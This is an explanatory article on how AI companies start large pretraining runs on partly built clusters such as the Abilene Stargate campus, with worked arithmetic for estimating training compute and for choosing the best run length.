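# Starting large AI training runs on unfinished clusters, and estimating their compute from public evidence

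## What a large training run needs and how a cluster comes into service

Companies train large AI models on clusters, which are groups of thousands of specialised chips with network links fast enough for all of them to work on one job. The biggest clusters now fill several buildings on a campus, which builders finish one after another, often over a year or more. A company can therefore start training in the part that already works. In staged pretraining, the company starts a run on part of a planned cluster and extends that run to more of the cluster as builders complete it. Companies seldom confirm that they have done this or publish how much computation a model took, so outsiders have to infer both from construction records, power supplies and chip counts.

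The campus that Oracle operates for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, shows the difficulty. It has eight buildings and is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. On 9 March 2026 Oracle announced that two of the buildings were fully operational. The other six were still under construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Three days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in Washington "We are training right now on the first site in Abilene", as transcribed on the tracking page *GPT 6*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It said the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI training) at the Texas site, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 20 November Oracle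 said OpenAI had trained Astra at Abilene, but still described the campus as "nearly complete", according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.

The model was finished while the campus was still half-built. The companies' statements give the location and a rough number of chips, but not the training run's start and end dates or how fully it used the chips, which are also needed to estimate its compute.

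### Pretraining and what comes after it

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest phase of training. The model receives a huge body of text and other data, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, to reduce the error. In the next phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

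The distinction between pretraining and reinforcement learning matters when counting chips. In pretraining, the whole cluster usually contributes to the same update of the weights, so the chips need fast connections to one another. Reinforcement learning spends much of its computation on generating attempts, which separate groups of machines can do more independently. OpenAI's release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and "training" could refer to any of these. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's research vice-president, was more specific, telling a briefing that the company had for the first time used more than 100,000 GPUs for *pretraining* at the Texas site, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai).

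Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. By convention, the count covers only the final run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of models and data centres, explains this convention in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. As the title indicates, a new model does not always take a bigger run than the last. Experiments and failed attempts take additional compute. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for a model's whole development at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. A cluster that has been busy for six months may not have spent all that time on one model.

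### Two routes to the number

The hardware route multiplies four quantities:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Peak FLOP/s comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run spends on useful training work. It falls well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and each other, and no workload divides perfectly among thousands of processors. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as the typical range for large runs.

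The Nvidia H100, the field's usual yardstick, has a peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format (1e15 means 1 followed by 15 zeros). At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 4e19 useful operations per second, or about 3e26 FLOP over three months (about 7.8 million seconds). The total would be 2.3e26 at 30% utilisation and 3.9e26 at 50%, so a reasonable disagreement about utilisation changes the estimate by less than a factor of two.

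By the same arithmetic, one H100 contributes about 1e21 FLOP per month, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers. A commenter named romeo gave this figure in a footnote to a reply to Vladimir_Nesov, a LessWrong writer whose compute estimates circulate widely. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. At romeo's rate, that is a million H100-months, or ten months on a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

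The formula uses the product of chips and time, so fifty thousand chips running for six months give the same total as a hundred thousand running for three, if utilisation is equal. If the number of chips changes partway through, the estimator adds up the chip-months from each period. The time is often unknown. Cottier and colleagues found the length of training runs difficult to determine because of a lack of public information.

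The other route starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter needed to train on one token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The software then works backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error, and this backward pass takes about twice as many operations, or four. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a fuller derivation, in which the backward pass needs two calculations per layer, one for the layer's weights and one for its inputs. The formula counts only "active" parameters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so the other parameters aren't used.

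Training a model with 405 billion parameters, all active, on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.5e13, or about 3.6e25 FLOP. By the rule of thumb, that is 36,000 H100-months.

Epoch AI prefers to estimate compute from parameter and token counts where a developer publishes both, because this requires no guess about utilisation. Developers of the largest closed models generally publish neither, so estimators must rely on hardware, running time and utilisation, which is less reliable. If the hardware and running time are known and only utilisation is assumed, Epoch AI can still grade the estimate "confident", meaning within a factor of three. If the estimator must also infer the hardware and time, as for GPT-4, the grade drops to "speculative", meaning within a factor of about 31 in either direction.

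### Why the number format can double the count

BF16 and FP8 are number formats that use 16 and 8 bits per number. Shorter numbers need less memory traffic and smaller multiplying circuits, so the same chip can process more of them per second. For the H100, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a peak of 1.979e15 FLOP/s in FP8, about twice the BF16 rate. The three-month run in the example above therefore comes to 3e26 FLOP in BF16 and 6e26 in FP8, if utilisation stays the same. Vladimir_Nesov gives the same figures for the models that companies trained on about 100,000 H100s in 2024.

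The additional operations let the cluster process more tokens or train a larger model in the same time. Although an FP8 operation is less precise than a BF16 one, Epoch AI counts them equally in its model database. Training takes six operations per parameter per token in either format, so if a developer disclosed the number of parameters and tokens, the training compute could be calculated directly.

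Epoch AI's data-centre team believes, to the best of its knowledge, that most frontier training now uses eight-bit number formats. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), which counts runs per month, uses 16-bit rates to match GPT-4's training. Either format is a sensible basis for an estimate, but figures based on different formats can't be compared without a conversion. Nvidia's data sheets also normally list rates "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip certain zeros and are double the rates that apply to ordinary training. Using the H100's listed FP8 figure of 3.958e15 for a run that used BF16 would overstate the compute fourfold.

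### From cleared land to the first job

A campus begins with land and permits. Builders need local approval for the buildings and the water supply, and usually for air quality too, because backup diesel generators and gas turbines pollute. Crews clear the ground, then put up walls and roofs, the stage known as the shell. (Satellites and permit files make much of this visible from outside.)

A cluster also needs a lot of cooling and power. A rack like those at Abilene holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air alone cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it. Electricity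 comes from the grid through a substation, from turbines on the site, or from one and then the other. Epoch AI describes Abilene as starting on its own gas generation and connecting to the grid to scale up.

Then the racks go in, and technicians connect them to power, coolant and the network. The network determines whether a building full of chips can join a pretraining run or can only work on its own. At Abilene, Oracle is deploying a cluster design that keeps the chips of a gigawatt-scale campus within a two-kilometre radius to shorten the delay between them. Before giving the new machines real jobs, the operator runs them under heavy load to expose faulty chips, bad cables and leaks. Engineers call this test period burn-in.

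These steps overlap across a campus. The first building needs its own roof, cooling, racks and a share of the power supply, so it can start running before the eighth has a roof. Epoch AI estimates that each Abilene building needs about 147 megawatts, including cooling, so the site can use the first power it gets long before it has enough for every building. The owner also has a financial reason to switch on what is ready, because chips lose value even while idle.

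At Abilene the gap was almost fourteen months, measured from a satellite image of 26 September 2025 to Oracle's "nearly complete" statement in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes the first two buildings in the image as "likely fully operational", and an Oracle fact sheet (2025) from the same month described the campus as "already up and running". In March 2026 two buildings were running training and inference (the use of finished models to answer requests), and the other six were due by the middle of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026). Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin may have a similar gap. In late 2025 Epoch AI forecast a first phase in March 2026 and full operation by September 2027.

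A building can also go out of service after it opens. Tom's Hardware mentions that winter weather at Abilene disrupted the liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for days. An estimate that assumes continuous operation from the opening date will miss this lost time.

### IT power and facility power

Announcements usually give a campus's size in megawatts or gigawatts, which can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the power used by the chips, the rest of the servers and the network. Facility power is the power used by the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Unless it has better evidence about a site, Epoch AI assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

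The Epoch AI data-centre database lists Abilene at 824 megawatts of IT power. Multiplying by 1.4 gives about 1,150 megawatts for the facility, close to the 1.2 gigawatts planned for the eight buildings. Someone who mistook the facility figure for IT power would overestimate the number of chips the site could run by roughly 40%.

Even a correct IT figure measures a site's power capacity, and according to the same database, large AI sites on average draw only 60 to 80% of it because of idle time and maintenance. More power also doesn't always mean more computation. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana leads the list by IT power, with 1,037 megawatts against 946 for Colossus 2 in Memphis. But Colossus 2, which uses different chips, has the greater computing capacity, equal to about 1.1 million H100s against 0.8 million.

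### What Abilene leaves open

Staged pretraining could explain how a company trained a model at an unfinished campus. A simpler explanation is that the company trained the whole model in the first buildings while the others were still under construction.

The chip counts fit the simpler explanation fairly well. The developer, Crusoe, has said that each Abilene building can hold up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units. The industry uses "GPU" loosely, but Vladimir_Nesov argues that these units must be individual chips. Two buildings would then hold up to 100,000 chips, and all eight up to 400,000. After the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Astra was trained on a little over 100,000 GPUs and mentioned plans to bring 400,000 online, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model*. Those numbers appear to match two buildings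 and then the full campus, but this is an inference, and PC Gamer does not place the 400,000 at Abilene. Read strictly, "more than 100,000" would exceed the capacity of two buildings and suggest a third, but round numbers from press briefings are too imprecise to settle this. None of these statements gives the number of chips the run had in its first or last week.

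## How starting on part of a cluster changes run length and total compute

For a staged run, the hardware formula applies separately to each stage, within which the hardware stays the same:

training compute = sum over all stages of (chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Any of the four quantities can differ between stages. New buildings add chips, newer chips have higher peak performance, and utilisation may drop as the cluster grows. The effect of an early start is easiest to see when only the number of chips changes.

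### Four blocks and nine months

Suppose a cluster arrives in four equal blocks, at months 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the company wants a finished pretraining run at month 9. A block-month is one month of work by one block. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that each building there has about 127,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity). If a block were one such building, a block-month would be about 1.3e26 FLOP, at 1e21 FLOP per H100-month.

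A company that waits for the whole cluster starts at month 6 and runs four blocks for three months, which gives 12 block-months.

A company that starts at month 0 trains on one block for two months (2 block-months), then two blocks for two months (4), three blocks for two months (6) and four blocks for three months (12). Its run lasts nine months and totals 24 block-months, twice as much.

The company can also use the early start to finish sooner. If the model needs only 12 block-months, the staged run finishes at month 6, three months before the run that waited. It never uses the fourth block, which is free for other work as soon as it opens. Or the company can gain both compute and time by stopping at month 7.5. The staged run then has 18 block-months, 50% more than the waiting run, and finishes six weeks earlier.

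Starting dates in between give these results:

| Start of run | Blocks at start | Length if it ends at month 9 | Block-months by month 9 | Month when it reaches 12 block-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1 | 9 months | 24 | 6 |
| Month 2 | 2 | 7 months | 22 | 6.5 |
| Month 4 | 3 | 5 months | 18 | 7.5 |
| Month 6 | 4 | 3 months | 12 | 9 |

Most of the benefit comes from the second and third blocks. Starting at month 2 instead of month 0 shortens the run from nine months to seven and reduces its compute by only 2 of 24 block-months. A company could easily prefer the later start, since starting at month 0 commits it to a training method two months sooner.

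The head start adds 12 block-months no matter how long the run continues after month 6, so the percentage gain is smaller for a longer run. By month 18 the staged run would have 60 block-months and the waiting run 48, a gain of 25% instead of 100%. The time saved stays at three months, because the full cluster takes three months to do 12 block-months of work.

These figures leave out the time, and perhaps the utilisation, that the run loses whenever a block is added. They also cover only this run, though a company that waits to start it would presumably use the early blocks for other work.

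### When capacity grows steadily

With many small deliveries, a straight line is a simpler description than a staircase. Let capacity rise from zero at month 0 to its full value F at month R, and then stay there. A run that starts at month s, during the growth period, and ends at month T, after it, gets:

compute = F × [(T − R) + (R² − s²)/(2R)]

The first term covers the time after the cluster is complete, when the run has all of F. The second comes from the growth period, when capacity rises from F × s/R at the start of the run to F at completion, so it averages F × (R + s)/(2R). Multiplying that average by the R − s months of growth gives F × (R² − s²)/(2R).

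For the four-block cluster, F is 4 blocks and R is 6 months. With s = 0 and T = 9, the formula gives 4 × (3 + 3) = 24 block-months, the same as the staircase. For a start at month 2, it gives 22.7 rather than the staircase's 22, which is close enough for most purposes.

The first months add little compute because of the s² term in the formula. A run that misses the first half of the growth period loses only a quarter of the compute available in that period, and one that misses the first quarter loses a sixteenth. For a cluster that grows over twelve months and a run that ends at month 15, starting at month 0 gives a fifteen-month run with as much compute as the full cluster would provide in nine months. Starting at month 3 shortens the run to twelve months and reduces its compute to 8.6 full-cluster months. Starting at month 6 gives a nine-month run with 7.5 full-cluster months of compute,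 and starting at month 12 gives a three-month run with 3.

Large buildouts tend to come online gradually. According to Nesov, a meaningful fraction of the systems is usually online several months to a year before the bulk of them. He explains that factories and construction crews have limited capacity, so each component takes months or even years to produce in volume, and the first 20% of everything is ready well before the rest. His argument is about hardware generations across the industry, and a single campus can grow much less regularly.

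Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, give a more general formula that works like the block-by-block count. The hardware a company owns at the start contributes for the whole run, and each later purchase contributes from its arrival to the end. They use the formula to find the run length that gives the most compute by a deadline, while the company's hardware budget grows and chips get cheaper. The best length is about nine months if the company can't add hardware during the run, because an earlier start would tie it to a smaller budget, and 3.6 years if it can, because new money can go into the run as it comes in. The 3.6-year figure leaves out improvements in training methods. When Sevilla and colleagues include them, and assume that a run keeps the method it began with, the best length is 10.2 months with added hardware and 6.5 months without. The exact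 numbers depend on growth rates from 2022 and earlier, but in both comparisons the best run is longer when the company can add chips.

### Why a long run is not necessarily a large one

Even without staging, the length of a run is a poor guide to its compute. In a table of training runs from Epoch AI, GPT-4 took 95 days and an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 89 days and 3.8e25 FLOP, and xAI's Grok 3 took 90 days and 3.5e26 FLOP. Grok 3 therefore used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in a run of similar length. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days, about twice as long as Llama, but used a tenth of the compute, 3.8e24 FLOP.

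Staging further weakens the connection between run length and total compute, because the hardware changes during the run. On a fixed cluster, a run that lasts three times as long does three times the work. In the four-block example, the staged run lasts nine months, three times as long as the run that waited, but does only twice the work. It uses about 2.7 blocks on average, for a total of 24 block-months. Multiplying its nine months by the final four blocks would give 36 block-months, which is 50% too high.

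Epoch AI found that since 2018 the number of chips per training run has grown by about 1.7 times a year, training time by 1.5 times and the speed of each chip by 1.4 times. Longer runs therefore account for a large part of the growth in training compute. If companies now lengthen runs by starting them on unfinished clusters, a given increase in training time will add less compute than it did when all the hardware was there from the first day. Epoch AI thinks companies can add new chips partway through a run "with engineering effort", but it did not count how many have done so.

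### A late block of faster chips

Now suppose that the fourth block has the same number of chips as the others, but each chip is 2.5 times as fast. This is roughly how a GB200 compares with an H100, since Epoch AI treats 50,000 GB200s as about 127,000 H100-equivalents. From month 6, the cluster works as fast as 5.5 of the original blocks instead of 4.

By month 9, the staged run has 28.5 block-months and the waiting run has 16.5. The staged run is still 12 block-months ahead because the first six months are unchanged, but its advantage has fallen from 100% to 73%. The waiting run now reaches 12 block-months at about month 8.2, so starting early saves 2.2 months instead of 3. If most of a cluster's capacity comes in the last delivery, starting on the earlier blocks adds little. A staged run that stops at month 6 does not benefit from the faster chips.

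The calculation optimistically assumes that old and new chips can work together at the same utilisation. Mixing them within one run may also be uncommon. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a test of the model by a student in a 2023 mentorship programme, points out that new chips come out only every one to two years, so most runs finish without overlapping a release. GPT-4 may be an exception. According to a secondhand account, which the student heard from people associated with the open research group EleutherAI, OpenAI changed the hardware midway through training and this made the run longer.

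### When a delivery is late

If the fourth block arrives at month 7 instead of month 6, the staged run loses one block-month and has 23 by month 9, a loss of about 4%. The waiting run can't start until month 7. It gets 8 block-months by month 9 instead of 12, a loss of a third, because three working blocks have stood by for a month waiting for the fourth. (The company could of course start on those three, and it would then have a staged run after all.)

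If each company instead keeps to its planned compute and lets the finishing date move, the same delay makes the waiting run finish a full month late, while the staged run needs only about a week on the full cluster to make up its missing block-month.

For a staged run that ends at month 9, a one-month delay to any one of the four blocks reduces total compute by one block-month. For the company that wants only 12 block-months as soon as possible, the effect depends on which block is late. A one-month delay to any one of the first three moves its finish from month 6 to month 6.25, and a delay to the fourth has no effect. If the second, third and fourth blocks all slip by a month, the staged run completes 21 block-months by month 9 and reaches 12 at about month 6.7. The waiting run completes 8 block-months by month 9, the same as when only the last block was late.

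So faster chips at the end reduce the relative advantage of starting early, while delays at the end increase it.

### The same arithmetic at Abilene

Abilene's buildings are nearly equal blocks of capacity. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* describes the second phase as six more buildings identical to the first two, and Epoch AI gives every building the same capacity. This table uses Epoch AI's dates to work out how much compute a staged run could have had there. The hypothetical run starts on 26 September 2025, adds each building as soon as it opens and ends on 31 December 2026. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI did this.

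| From | Buildings open | Days in stage | Building-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 89 | 89 |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 150 | 300 |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 110 | 440 |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 52 | 312 |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 60 | 480 |

The total is 1,621 building-days, or about 6.8e27 FLOP at the same rate per H100-month as before. The first two stages take up 52% of the run's calendar time and supply 24% of its compute. A run that waited for all eight buildings and ended on the same day would total 480 building-days, less than a third as much compute.

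The steady-growth formula is less accurate here than in the four-block example. It gives 2,084 building-days, almost 30% too many, because only one or two buildings were open for the first eight months of the thirteen-month expansion. When construction speeds up towards the end, the early stages supply even less than they would under steady growth.

TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* gave mid-2026 as the completion date for Abilene's last six buildings. If that means 1 July, two opened more than five weeks early, two were ten weeks late and two were about four months late. Compared with all six opening on schedule, the hypothetical staged run loses 16% of its compute and the waiting run loses 67%.

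The opening dates are uncertain. The September 2026 date has the firmest support, since Oracle told investors that day that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI worked out the others from satellite images, permit filings and less specific company statements. Crusoe announced that the first phase, made up of the first two buildings, was live on 30 September 2025. But a satellite image from 26 September still showed construction at the second building, so Epoch AI puts its opening in late December, the completion date in a regulatory filing. An opening in September would add 89 building-days to the staged run, or about 5%. The November 2026 date for the last two buildings is also an estimate, since Oracle gave no date for them on its September call with investors. If they opened on 1 December, the staged run would lose about 4% of its compute and the waiting run would lose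 half.

A building has no single opening date. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when the first computers are online, according to Epoch AI, which by default allows 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, also notes a lag between a data centre becoming operational and its GPUs doing so. Work can also begin before a building is full. In July 2025, a month after the first racks arrived at Abilene, OpenAI announced in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) that it had begun "early training and inference workloads" there, two months before the first date in the table. The announcement does not specify whether the training was pretraining. If the first building filled up evenly over the three months to late September, it could have supplied another 45 building-days,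 less than 3% of the staged run's total, while making the run three months longer.

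## When it pays to start before the cluster is finished

Starting early never reduces the total work a training run does, measured in block-months, because the extra months can only add to it. But the company has to commit sooner. It has to use the training method it has on the first day, and it can't use the first buildings for anything else in the meantime.

### The best start for a fixed deadline

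Sevilla and colleagues begin with a company that has a fixed sum to spend on chips and must finish its model by time T. If it buys the chips and starts the run at time S, it gets:

compute = budget × H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

H₀ is the computing rate that a dollar buys at time 0, and g is the yearly rate at which that figure improves. If the company puts off the start by a day, its money buys slightly more computing power, a gain of g/365. But the run also loses a day, which is 1/365 divided by its length in years. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the loss, and the two are equal when:

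T − S = 1/g

Neither the budget nor the deadline affects the result. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years. At that rate, g is 0.281 and the best run lasts about 3.55 years.

Budgets were growing about 2.8 times a year, a continuous rate of 1.03, which was much faster than chips were improving. If the company has to buy all its hardware at the start, a delay gives it a larger budget as well as better chips. The two rates add up to 1.31, so the best length for a training run falls to 1/1.31 years, or 9.1 months.

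### When new chips can join the run

The case closest to staging lets the company spend new money on hardware during the run:

compute = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du, for u from S to T

H is again the computing rate per dollar, I is the company's total budget so far, and I′ is the rate at which new money comes in. The first term covers the hardware bought at the start, and the integral covers purchases at each later time u.

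A delay now makes the first purchase larger, because more money has come in by then, but it makes later purchases smaller by the same amount, because that money has already been spent. These effects cancel, leaving only the improvement in hardware to weigh against the lost time, so the best length goes back to 1/0.281, or 3.55 years.

The case for starting early can be even stronger on a half-built campus. If the company has already ordered the chips for every building, a later start doesn't change which chips arrive or what they cost. The best time to start is then the day the first block works, unless the training method is improving.

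### Adding better training methods

In May 2026 Epoch AI added a case to the article, developed by Sebastian DeLorenzo, that combines growing hardware with improving methods. It multiplies the whole expression above by A(S), the efficiency of the method available on the starting day. The run keeps that method to the end. If methods improve at rate gM, hardware at gH and budgets at gI, the best length L satisfies:

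(1 + gM/(gI + gH)) × gH × L + gM × gI/(gI + gH)² × (e^((gI + gH) × L) − 1) = 1

The equation has no algebraic solution for L, but a computer finds one easily. Sevilla and colleagues set gM at 0.541, about 1.7 times a year, which gives 10.2 months. With the other rates unchanged, methods that improve 3 times a year reduce the best length to 6.7 months, and methods that improve 6 times a year reduce it to 4.8. (The article's text still contains some figures from before its corrections, such as a limit of under three months for fixed hardware. Its table has the corrected 6.5 months.)

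Growing budgets again shorten the run here, although they cancelled out before. A staged run starts on a small cluster, so its first days supply little compute, while a better method would make all the later hardware more productive. Under any construction schedule, it is therefore better to wait another month if methods would improve in that month by a larger percentage than the share of the run's total compute that the month would supply.

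### Breaking even with four blocks

In the four-block example with a deadline at month 9, starting at month 0 gives 24 block-months, against 12 for a company that waits until month 6. But the company that waits uses a method that is six months newer. If methods become 4 times as efficient each year, they double in six months, and the two runs are equal. At 3 times a year, the early start is ahead by about 15%, and at 6 times a year it is behind by 18%.

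Those two starting dates are the extremes, though. This table shows the results for all four delivery dates, counted in block-months with the method of month 0:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Start at month 0 | Month 2 | Month 4 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 24 | 23.0 | 19.6 | 13.7 |
| 3× | 24 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 20.8 |
| 4× | 24 | 27.7 | 28.6 | 24 |
| 6× | 24 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 29.4 |
| 10× | 24 | 32.3 | 38.8 | 37.9 |

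Waiting for the whole cluster is not the best choice in any row of the table, and it becomes the best of the four start dates only if methods improve more than about 11-fold a year. Faster progress mostly favors starting with two or three blocks instead of one.

The deadline matters as much as the rate of progress. If both runs continue to month 18, the early one has only 25% more compute, and the two come out equal if training methods improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, starting before the fourth block arrives is worthwhile only if the company wants its model within about eight months of the block's arrival. With a later deadline, the full cluster has enough time to do the work with a newer method.

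Abilene's uneven schedule leads to a similar result. For the hypothetical run that ends on 31 December 2026, suppose methods improve threefold each year. Starting with the first building in September 2025 gives 1,621 building-days. Starting with all eight in November 2026 gives 480, but with a method more than a year newer, so they are equivalent to about 1,600 building-days with the September 2025 method. Of the dates when buildings opened, the best one to start on is 23 May 2026, when the site had four buildings. The run would then last a little over seven months and do the equivalent of about 2,500 building-days with the September 2025 method, over 50% more than at either extreme. These figures are only arithmetic on Epoch AI's estimated dates.

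### How fast methods improve

The rate of 1.7 times a year comes from a study of image recognition. Most later estimates for language models are higher and very uncertain. They measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls.

Anson Ho collected several of these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). A 2024 estimate for pretraining is 3 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 64. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, gives 6 times a year by its main method, with intervals from 2 to 50 across model families. Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It includes progress in post-training (the work after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning).

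Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a lower figure, about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He averaged four estimates and gave half the weight to the falling cost of running finished models, because he was asking how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support, so his average is a less direct guide to training.

Few models have both a known training compute and comparable test scores, which is one reason the ranges are so wide. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that would be fivefold progress in a month, or 5¹² times in a year. Ho also assumes in his statistical model that all companies have equally good software at any moment. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this assumption could make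 the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. It finds that the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. The rate of catching up is also weak evidence of how quickly a company training the most capable model so far can reduce its compute, because some of the models that catch up learn from the output of larger ones, and the leading company may have no larger model to learn from.

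So the company in the example should start early if the rate of progress is 3 times a year, but wait for the third block if it is Ho's 10 times a year. However, these figures cover every kind of progress, including improvements that a company could add to a run it had already started.

### What a company can change during the run

The break-even calculation should count only the improvements that starting early rules out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a LessWrong essay, sorts progress into types, which helps to distinguish these improvements from the rest.

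The first type is the core learning algorithm: the model's architecture, its tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and the optimiser, which computes each update of the weights. The architecture and tokeniser are hard to replace mid-run because the learned weights depend on them. The essay estimates that, apart from the Transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models) and choosing its settings correctly, such improvements have produced a combined gain of less than 10 times since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, the four-block company should start at month 0, which gives it 24 block-months, compared with 13.7 if it waits, and the best run length from the May 2026 equation rises to about 14 months. The estimate comes from someone who admits to having no experience of training language models, but it draws partly on experiments.

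*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports those experiments and attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the Transformer. Most of the rest came from a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. Both changes help more as training compute grows, so measured efficiency kept rising for years after the switch. Waiting six months doesn't give a company that kind of progress, because it already has the Transformer and needs only more compute, which an early start provides. Tadepalli calculates from the same research that the gains that don't depend on scale came to only about 2.6 times between 2012 and 2023. However, the experiments were small, and Ho notes that the paper extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude to reach the compute of large models.

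Developers can add other improvements after a run has started. Faster code for the same calculation is the easiest to add. The essay mentions FlashAttention, a more efficient way to compute one part of a Transformer, which made some training setups up to three times as fast. Developers can also add techniques for handling longer documents late in the run, because a model trained mostly on short texts needs relatively little further training to handle long ones. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so developers can keep improving their methods for it until pretraining ends.

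Data is probably the most important case, since Ho attributes much of the recent progress to better data. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes how developers of many recent models already change the data deliberately, in a mid-training phase where they lower the learning rate (the size of each update) and train on high-quality data. The same paper finds that for some tasks a model doesn't need to see any of the relevant data during pretraining if the later training is done well. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) explains that developers keep some general data in the mixture during this phase because switching entirely to specialised data can damage the model's other abilities. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, argues that a single mixture chosen before training is unlikely to remain the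 best one throughout. A staged run is well suited to late changes in data because, in the four-block example, it does half its work after month 6.

The effects of changing the optimiser are less certain. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with different proportions of the AdamW and Muon optimisers in pretraining and fine-tuning. The combination had only weak and inconsistent effects on benchmark scores, although models forgot less of their pretraining when the optimisers in the two phases matched. The paper tested a switch between phases, and a switch in the middle of pretraining could have different effects.

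Some evidence suggests that accumulated changes make training less efficient. OpenAI kept modifying the architecture and settings of OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2, while training it. It then trained a new version from scratch with the final setup, which needed only 20% as much training and won 98% of its games against the original. OpenAI Five learned by reinforcement learning, and the new version benefited from everything the developers had learned the first time, so the fivefold reduction overstates what waiting alone would achieve. Still, a company that keeps updating an old run may end up with a worse model than one that starts again.

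If the staged run could adopt every improvement at month 6, it would always come out ahead, because it would then do the same 12 block-months of work as the waiting run, with the same method, on top of the 12 it had already done. If only half of the improvement, on a logarithmic scale, can go into the run at month 6 and the other half requires a fresh start, the break-even rate of improvement rises from a factor of 4 a year to about 7. An early start would then still be slightly ahead at a factor of 6 a year.

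### The nine-month limit

In 2025 Epoch AI compared the best length for a training run with the trend in actual runs. It looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out, and found that their training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). To calculate the best length, Epoch AI assumed that methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and that the computing power a dollar buys improves by a factor of 1.35. Adding the natural logarithms of these two factors and taking the inverse gives 8.6 months, with a confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. The trend would reach that length around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere between August 2025 and September 2029.

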